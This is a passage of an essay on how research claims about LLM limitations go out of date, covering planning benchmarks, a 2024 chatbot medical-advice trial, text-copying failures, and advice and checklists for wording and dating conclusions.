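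The title of the September paper keeps the claim that LLMs can't plan by putting o1 in a new class, "large reasoning models". The distinction was defensible because OpenAI had trained o1 differently. But most people now call reasoning models LLMs too, and anyone who does will think the title covers models it was meant to exclude.

#### Harder problems and newer models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including lift control, deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The conventional planners, LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per task.

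| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The test by Corrêa and colleagues isn't a strict replication of PlanBench, since the tasks and prompt are different. These differences hardly matter for overturning the old result, because success on harder tasks is enough to refute the claim that LLMs cannot plan. They do matter for explaining why the result changed. GPT-4.1 came out only four months before GPT-5 and scored a tenth as much. Corrêa and colleagues think this gap is probably due to GPT-5's training for reasoning. Running GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning effort would have helped show how much of the gap came from reasoning during the test.

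Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could easily be chance, because the totals for each domain imply that at least 79 tasks were solved by only one of the two. Gemini was far ahead in the sandwich-making domain (44 tasks to 23) and far behind in the one about planetary rovers (16 to 31). It is safer to describe the two models as roughly level overall, with different strengths, than to call Gemini better.

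The tasks were new examples of existing kinds of task. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains even with random names, and it may have learned ways of solving them in training. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen less in those four domains than in the others. It fell by a net seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in those four and from 141 to 134 in the other four, so familiarity with the domain can't explain much of the result.

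Research has since moved to narrower questions. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts that frontier models can find valid plans and examines how good the plans are. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a plan works, and they say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

### Chatbots and medical advice from 2024 to 2026

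A large British trial is harder to re-run because it tested people as well as models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 adults written scenarios and asked what care they would need and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used one chatbot, and a control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

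The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which reuses the conversations, identifies the Llama model as the 70-billion-parameter version. All three models came out in April or May 2024. They were three to six months old during data collection, which ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024. They were 21 or 22 months old when the paper appeared on 9 February 2026, so most of the ageing happened after the experiment.

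When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups were about equally good at choosing the right level of care.

Public criticism focused on which models were tested. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose's objection that the trial covered only these three, and adds that ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. The criticism is fair when applied to the publicity. The University of Oxford (2026) announced the result with a statement that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", and the research group's page on the trial says that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". The paper is more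 careful, saying that none of the tested models were ready and that it is unclear whether better benchmark scores would help real users.

#### How much of the failure depends on the model

The transcripts show that accuracy fell at two points. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Many participants left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant filled in more of it in only seven of those. Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

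More medical knowledge could do little to reduce either loss, because GPT-4o was already within about five points of a perfect score when it had all the facts. A newer model could still do much better by asking the right questions and giving one clear recommendation. Those abilities depend on the model and its instructions, so the result isn't a fixed fact about people.

The same pattern appeared with models from three companies. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter argues that a problem shared by several outdated models deserves much more attention than their scores, because it may be a general limitation. He accepts that a newer GPT might do better on this task but wants experimental data before anyone claims that it does. Iacono expects findings about human behaviour to stay valid longer than capability scores, though he hasn't tested this.

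A small test from July 2026 suggests that part of the problem remained. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases, each opening with a vague message such as "chest hurt". In nine of the 12 combinations of case and model, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines, although the patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin.

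When Hua and colleagues then added an instruction to ask about urgent signs first, instances of early advice fell from nine to zero, so the setting clearly matters. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about illness or medicines at the start of the vomiting case. Hua and colleagues ran each combination once, scripted the patient's messages, and didn't use Google's or Anthropic's strongest models. The test shows that incomplete information could still be a problem in 2026, but not whether real people would now do better with a chatbot than without one.

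Answering that question requires another trial. Replacing the participants with LLMs would be cheaper, but when Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients did better than the real ones and barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A suitable design would have four chatbot groups, using an old and a new model, each with and without an instruction like Hua's. It would also need a new control group, because people now see AI-written summaries in ordinary search results. The scenarios should be new as well, since the originals are public.

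Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, and about 300 people supplied the 600 responses in each group. Paying participants for all five groups at that rate would cost about £3,400, before platform fees and staff time. Until someone runs such a trial, we won't know whether the finding holds for current models.

### Failures that remain

Replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones hurt LLMs in the early PlanBench tests, and it still did in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-5 solved fewer tasks with random names in each of the eight domains. But the loss has shrunk, from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better with random names in one domain. Quoting the size of the effect from a 2023 paper would therefore badly overstate it for the best model tested.

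Models from 2026 still fail at a simpler task, copying text exactly. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports tests on strings of 128 to 4,095 characters made from two symbols, and on lists of 200 to 500 items. Every model became less accurate as the input grew, and strings with many repeated parts were especially hard. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), posted three months later, again found that models that copy random strings accurately fail on repetitive ones. When the string was one character repeated 300 times, Qwen3.5 wrote too many characters, stopped too early or returned nothing.

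Earlier exposure to the test can't explain these failures, and neither can missing information, because the prompt contains the whole answer. Neither paper repeats a study from 2023 or 2024, so together they show that the weakness exists now but not how long it has lasted. The weakness applies to models that write out the copy themselves, but a model that can run code could copy the string with a single command.

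### Why these cases give no reversal rate

In each case, the broad claim splits into narrower ones with different outcomes. By late 2025, "LLMs can't plan" was wrong about finding valid plans, but conventional planners are still better at finding the shortest one, so it is unclear whether to count the claim as reversed. The old vulnerability results split in the same way. The evidence is also incomplete in every case. The triage re-run compared new models with the old product's published answers, the planning studies never tested GPT-5 with its reasoning turned down, and the medical trial included no current model.

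Even with clean comparisons, a count of known re-runs would be biased toward reversals. Researchers are more likely to repeat a famous claim that a new model seems to contradict, and a reversal makes a more interesting paper than another failure. A failure that persists in current models may also disappear with the next release, so any reported rate would need to include the date of the count.

To estimate the reversal rate, a team would have to draw old negative claims at random, decide beforehand what counts as a reversal, re-run all of them and publish every result. A sample of 100 would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 18,574 papers in the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor would be a good source. The team would also have to report how many studies it couldn't repeat because the questions, patient records or original models were no longer available.

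## Wording a conclusion and checking someone else's

Re-running a study can correct an old claim, but authors can often avoid the need for correction by matching the claim to their tests. "LLMs are poor at vulnerability identification" doesn't specify which LLMs. It could cover anything from a few named models to every LLM, present and future, and a broader claim needs more evidence.

### A ladder of claims

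*VulnLLMEval*, a 2024 study of ten open-weight models on Linux kernel code, is a useful example because its abstract refers simply to "LLMs". The table rewords the study's finding at five levels.

| Models covered | Reworded claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The named models | "In our 2024 tests, ten open-weight models, listed below, could not tell vulnerable Linux kernel code from patched code." | A sound test of those ten |
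| Models of that size or generation | "Open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters released by July 2024 could not..." | Several families from that group, including the likeliest to succeed |
| Models available at a date | "No LLM on public sale in September 2024 could..." | The strongest public models of that month, in good configurations |
| All current LLMs | "No current LLM can..." | The strongest models, including restricted ones, tested again after each major release |
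| All possible LLMs | "No LLM will ever..." | A proof, or a gap in the input that no model could fill |

Zibaeirad and Vieira's tests support the claim about the ten models. They partly support the claim about models of that size, because the ten came from three developers but didn't include any Qwen or DeepSeek models. They can't support a claim about every model on sale in September 2024, because they didn't cover any GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

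A claim about the models available on a given date needs a different way of choosing models. Camporese and Massacci used their leaderboard rule to pick two models in April 2025, and planned to record the versions because newer ones "may quickly outperform them". Two models provide weak support for a general claim, but readers can at least see which month the claim describes.

"No current LLM can" is much harder to defend than "no LLM on sale in September 2024 could", because the meaning of "current" depends on when someone reads it. Someone who opens a 2024 paper in November 2026 will take the word to include Claude Fable 5.2, which the authors could not have tested. "Current" suits a regularly updated leaderboard, but an ordinary paper should give a date.

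Very few studies can support a conclusion about all possible LLMs. The argument about the unseen helper function applies to every model, but it is about a limit of the input, so its conclusion should be about detectors that see only one function.

An author could name all ten models and still overstate what they failed to do. "Poor" needs a comparison, such as guessing, a conventional analysis tool or a human reviewer. "Vulnerability identification" covers much more than answering yes or no when asked if a block of code is vulnerable.

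A conclusion can also be too cautious. A team that tests flagship models from several developers and finds the same failure in all of them should say so, because listing the results separately would hide the most useful finding.

### Why the qualifier belongs in the title and abstract

Authors often name the models in the methods section and admit under "limitations" that other models may behave differently, but write "LLMs" in the abstract. Many readers will see only the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor could get machine-readable full text for only 25.7% of the papers in their audit. Someone with access to a university library could open more, but a school administrator or a journalist often couldn't. Their invented examples include a buyer of educational software who hears that "AI shows promise in tutoring" and a policy adviser who reads that "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning", neither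 of whom is likely to look up which model was tested.

About half of the abstracts in the audit make a class-level claim, but it isn't always obvious which ones. When Gringras and Salahshoor ran their labelling prompt twice on the same abstracts, the labels matched 88.7% of the time. Some of the inconsistency is noise from the labelling model, but some abstracts are probably ambiguous, for instance because they name a model in one sentence and draw a conclusion about LLMs in the next. The qualifier matters most in the concluding sentence because people quote that one.

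In an experiment by Peters and colleagues on one-sentence scientific findings, the past tense lowered readers' ratings of how widely a finding applied by only 9% of the scale's range, and hedging lowered them by 7.5%. Changing "LLMs struggle" to "LLMs struggled" therefore helps a little, but most readers will probably still take the claim too broadly. The experiment doesn't show how much naming the models would help, but the better reason to name them is that it makes the sentence true.

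#### Clumsy titles

Qualified titles can be clumsy, but "Ten Open-Weight LLMs Fail to Tell Vulnerable Linux Code from Its Patch" is more interesting than the shorter "LLMs Struggle to Detect Software Vulnerabilities" because it describes what happened. An author who dislikes such titles can name only the topic and put the result in the abstract. Words such as "emerging", "recent" and "state-of-the-art" are poor substitutes for a date, since they stop being accurate as the models age.

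The qualifier in the abstract can be short. Gringras and Salahshoor's composite example needed only nine words: "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search". A study of twenty models can describe the group in the abstract and list the models in the methods.

#### Readers who drop the qualifier

A more serious objection is that people often drop the qualifier anyway. Ding and colleagues wrote about "existing models" in 2024, and by 2026 the finding had become a present-tense statement about language models. The University of Oxford referred to "AI" in its announcement of the medical-advice trial, although the paper's wording was more careful.

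A precise abstract lets anyone who checks it see when a later account claims more than the study found. If the abstract says "LLMs fail at diagnosis", a journalist who repeats that has quoted the research accurately, and the mistake is in the paper.

It may also help to make the tested model the subject of the sentence, as in "GPT-4o mini missed half of the diagnoses." If the sentence is instead "LLMs missed half of the diagnoses in tests with GPT-4o mini," cutting the end turns it into a claim about all LLMs. Whether putting the model first keeps qualifiers from being dropped as quickly is untested, but it is easy to try.

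### What the reporting guidelines require

Several groups have written guidance for studies that use or test LLMs. Most of it covers what authors should disclose rather than what they may conclude.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz and colleagues give the most direct rule about conclusions. They ask authors to limit claims to the models they evaluated, unless they test "a diverse and representative set of models" and acknowledge the limitations. This rule would have excluded the claim in *VulnLLMEval* that "LLMs often struggle". However, it doesn't define "diverse and representative", so an author could argue that ten models from three companies qualify. Evertz and colleagues say they don't intend their guidelines as a fixed checklist.

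They also show how easily careful writers can overstate a conclusion. They write that "claims about specific LLMs do not generalize to other models", which is too broad, since some claims do generalize. In their case study, they say more accurately that findings "do not necessarily transfer".

VERSIO-AI v1.2, the 13-item checklist by Gringras and Salahshoor, has three core items. Authors give the exact model version, declare which capability frame their claim covers, and state whether reasoning was on if the model has that option. The declared frame must match the tier they tested. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, this takes about 500 characters, or two sentences, in most papers. An invented example might read:

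> We tested GPT-5 mini (snapshot of 7 August 2025) in March 2026 with reasoning on at medium effort. Our conclusions concern low-cost models in everyday use, not frontier models.

The two sentences give a lot of information in very little space, but they go in the methods section, so an author could include them and still write "LLMs cannot" in the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to request the core items on submission and reviewers to check that the configuration supports the conclusion. The reviewers' check matters more, because only that would catch an unsupported claim in the abstract.

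The other two sets of guidance, as Gringras and Salahshoor describe them, are for particular fields. MI-CLEAR-LLM is for medical studies and covers details such as the model version, query date, exact prompt, web access and how the authors handled randomness in the answers. Baltes and 21 co-authors wrote eight items for software engineering research that uses LLMs as a tool. The items include model versions and configurations, prompts and logs, human validation, baseline models and limitations.

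| Guidance | Identifying the model | Limiting the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Chasing Shadows* | Version, access method and date; compression level for open models | Only the tested models, unless the set is diverse and representative |
| VERSIO-AI core items | Exact version and reasoning mode | Declared frame must match the tier tested |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Version, query date, prompt and web access | Not among the items described |
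| Baltes and colleagues | Versions, configurations, prompts and logs | A limitations item, but none on the wording of claims |

There is no good evidence that any of the four checklists changes what authors write. Ko and colleagues used one of them, MI-CLEAR-LLM, to review papers in leading medical journals. Nearly all the papers gave a model version, but only 54.1% gave the training cutoff, 50.9% the query date and 15.1% the handling of randomness. Authors evidently report what is easy to report, but we can't tell from these figures whether the checklist helped, because the papers appeared between November 2022 and June 2024, before the checklist was published.

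Comparing fields doesn't settle whether guidelines lead to full reporting either. Medicine has several established guidelines for AI studies, and its papers state the test date much more often than coding papers do. But only 1.28% of medical papers reported every setting that applied, compared with 2.42% of coding papers. If guidelines alone were enough, medicine should be ahead on both measures, but the fields differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test.

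VERSIO-AI is too new to have a track record. It is still open for comment, and Gringras and Salahshoor expect to revise the item on the declared frame. They plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but they note that even a clear improvement wouldn't show that the checklist caused it. A journal could test the checklist's effect sooner by sending the core items to a random half of its authors and comparing the two groups' abstracts.

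### Dating a claim

Even an accurately worded claim can go out of date. Iacono distinguishes a model's age from what he calls claim currency, the extent to which the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the products around them have changed. A study may still be the best evidence about the system it tested after 500 days, but a benchmark result may mislead people after only 20 if it is presented as a fact about "AI".

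Days are also only one measure of how out of date a study is. Two models of the same age can have very different numbers of successors. The product around a model can change too, through new search tools, memory or rules for routing requests. Iacono cites Anthropic's statement that requests to Claude Fable 5 could be passed to Opus 4.8 if they triggered Fable 5's safeguards, so a person testing "Fable 5" on such requests may have been scoring Opus 4.8.

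His framework sorts conclusions into four types. The examples in this table come from studies discussed earlier.

| Type of claim | Example | When it may go out of date | What authors should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | GPT-4 judged 12.9% of PrimeVul pairs correctly | After one major release | Date the wording, list newer models at acceptance, perhaps re-run some cases |
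| Behaviour of a product | A chatbot refuses certain questions | When the product, policy or access route changes | Report the full configuration and say what change would prompt a review |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Models plan worse when names are meaningless | Varies; the pattern may outlast the score | Retest typical failures and say which mechanism should carry over |
| Effects on people and institutions | People leave out important details when they ask a chatbot about symptoms | Often more slowly | Keep the model details and ask whether the effect depends on them |

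He sorts claims instead of papers because one study can make several kinds of claim. The British medical-advice trial reported both how well GPT-4o identified conditions and how people talked to it. The first result may need updating long before the second.

His cheapest proposal is a note that authors add when a journal accepts the paper. It lists the relevant models and product changes since data collection and says which conclusions they might affect. Authors who can't afford to re-run anything can still write it. He also wants results stated in the form "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C".

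Iacono followed his own rules in the paper, which he wrote with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. He noted that Google had published two more models between his data cutoff and submission, explained why they didn't affect his counts, and set a review for 17 July 2027 at the latest. He could not give the exact version of the model he used because ChatGPT doesn't show it.

The framework is sensible, but nobody has validated it, so it isn't known whether two reviewers would put the same claim in the same category. Authors also have an incentive to call a capability claim an "error pattern" if that makes it sound more durable.

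### Do qualitative findings last longer?

Reiter instead argues that quantitative comparisons between LLMs are valid for only a few months, while qualitative findings about what the technology can do, and how it fails, stay useful much longer. In the medical trial, people did better with GPT-4o than with Command R+. That result doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 is better than Command A, the successors to those models when he was writing. He adds that a prompt that works best on GPT-4o may not work best on GPT-5.4.

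Rankings of models go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the longest lead on its capabilities index since GPT-4 was o1's, which lasted a little over three months, so a paper that takes nine months to appear will probably name the wrong leader.

Old comparisons are still useful. A hospital that runs Llama 3 on its own computers needs to know how it compares with the alternatives it can install. Scores from several generations also show how fast models are improving at a task.

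Reiter considers the highest score in a group of models worth knowing because it shows how close a problem is to being solved. A high maximum stays informative for longer than a low one. If the best model of 2024 passed a test without having seen the answers, the best models of 2026 can probably pass it too, whereas a low maximum from 2024 may be out of date as soon as one new model is released.

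The results on qualitative findings are more mixed. All ten ordinary LLMs in the September 2024 planning tests failed badly when the names were unfamiliar, which is the kind of shared failure that interests Reiter most. But o1-preview did far better on the same problems in the same paper. Although the failure was qualitative and common to models from several companies, it already no longer described the best available model.

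Meaningless names still lowered the best models' scores in later tests, but by much less. Someone who remembered only the qualitative finding would badly overestimate how much the effect matters. Reiter himself claims only that a shared failure "may indicate" a fundamental limitation of current technology.

The findings that have held up best have causes outside the model, such as code missing from vulnerability tests or people leaving out details when they describe symptoms. Even then, a better model or prompt can change the outcome, as an added instruction did in the small test by Hua and colleagues. The finding from the medical trial that Reiter found most interesting was that researchers need high-quality experiments with people to learn how effective an LLM is. This lesson about method doesn't depend on a particular model.

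So asking whether a better model could change a finding is more useful than asking whether the finding is a number. The evidence for this is a handful of well-known cases, and nobody has measured how long a representative set of findings holds up.

### A checklist for reviewers and readers

These questions work for a paper, a press release or a single citation:

1. Which exact models did the authors test, and when?
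2. How far was the best of them from the strongest model available at the time?
3. Did each model get a fair set-up, with enough input, room to answer, and any reasoning or tools that the claim allows?
4. How did the authors count blank, unreadable and refused answers?
5. Is the score better than guessing or always giving the same answer?
6. Which models do the title, the abstract and the conclusion each cover, and does the evidence reach that far?
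7. Could a better model change the result, and has one come out since?
8. How would the conclusion read if it covered only what the evidence supports?

A bad answer to one question doesn't necessarily invalidate a study. If the models were far from the frontier, for example, the conclusion may still be correct for those models. A reader with only a minute can check which models the study tested, which models its conclusion covers, and whether testing newer models could have changed the result.

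#### "The LLMs are unpredictable"

Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2024), in *Code Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Code Llama, Gemma and CodeGemma and tested them on 200 functions. One of their findings is that "the LLMs are unpredictable". (The same three researchers wrote the 2026 study of ten small open models mentioned earlier.)

Sultana and colleagues identify the models well. They name all four in the abstract, and in the body they give the exact downloadable versions, all with 7 billion parameters, and report compressing them to four bits. They don't give the test dates. The models were far from the frontier, since Llama 2 7B scores 27 points below the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index. The team leaves larger versions to future work.

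The set-up is a bigger problem. They write that they trained the Gemma models on roughly 2,000 functions, but the settings they list stop training after ten steps of four functions each. If they used those settings, the models were trained on only 40 functions. They also counted a blank answer as "not vulnerable", so a model that returned nothing appeared to have missed a flaw. They don't report how often this happened.

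CodeGemma had the best F1 score, 58%. Its accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 44% of the test functions were vulnerable. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would therefore score about 61%, so CodeGemma's F1 score is not evidence that it could detect vulnerabilities.

Quoting the finding as "LLMs are unpredictable" would be unfair. Sultana and colleagues put "the" in front of "LLMs" and wrote "these new LLMs" a few lines later, so they may well have meant only the four they tested. They also sensibly advise readers to test a model separately on each task.

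The word "unpredictable" is too strong for the evidence, which consists of three sample outputs. In one, Llama 2 answered as instructed. In another, it described a flaw but then gave the code for "not vulnerable", and in the third, Gemma described a flaw and gave no code. There are no counts of these failures and no repeated runs, so the examples show only that two models sometimes broke the answer format. Poor training or prompting could explain that.

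The evidence supports this conclusion: "In 2024, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, fine-tuned on small samples and compressed to four bits, sometimes gave contradictory or incomplete answers about vulnerable code." This could help someone planning a similar set-up, but it is almost no evidence about GPT-4 or later models.

#### "AI struggles to learn from experience"

Epoch AI announced EBR-bench in a newsletter on 8 July 2026. The benchmark tests whether models improve when they repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. The newsletter words the result in three ways. Its subtitle mentions a board game that "AI can't master", a heading says that the benchmark "suggests AI struggles to learn from experience", and the text says "So far, we see little evidence of AI learning from experience."

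The sentence in the text is the most careful, because "so far" limits it to the tests up to that date and "little evidence" leaves room for a different result. The subtitle is the least careful, and it also makes a different claim, since a model could improve with every game without ever mastering it, or play brilliantly from the start without learning anything.

The newsletter doesn't name the models or give their scores, but it links to the full results. Anyone who wants to cite the finding should look there for the models, the number of games each one played, and how much the scores varied. They should especially check what a model could carry over from one game to the next. An LLM's parameters don't change while it plays, so if it starts each game without notes or a record of earlier ones, it has no experience to learn from.

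The words "AI" and "experience" are also too broad. Even if Epoch tested every leading model, results from one board game wouldn't show how well the models learn from experience in programming or customer service. A comparison with people would also help, because a model's slow progress would be less surprising if a person needed twenty attempts to learn the game.

Epoch keeps its claim up to date better than most authors do. It describes EBR-bench as a tool for detecting "if and when that changes", so it expects newer models to overturn the result and has a way to detect it when they do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released new flagships by late November, so anyone repeating the July heading in the present tense should check the latest scores first.

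Until then, a safe version is "In Epoch AI's tests up to July 2026, models showed little sign of improving over repeated games of Earthborne Rangers." Anyone who has seen the full results can replace "models" with the names of the models tested.
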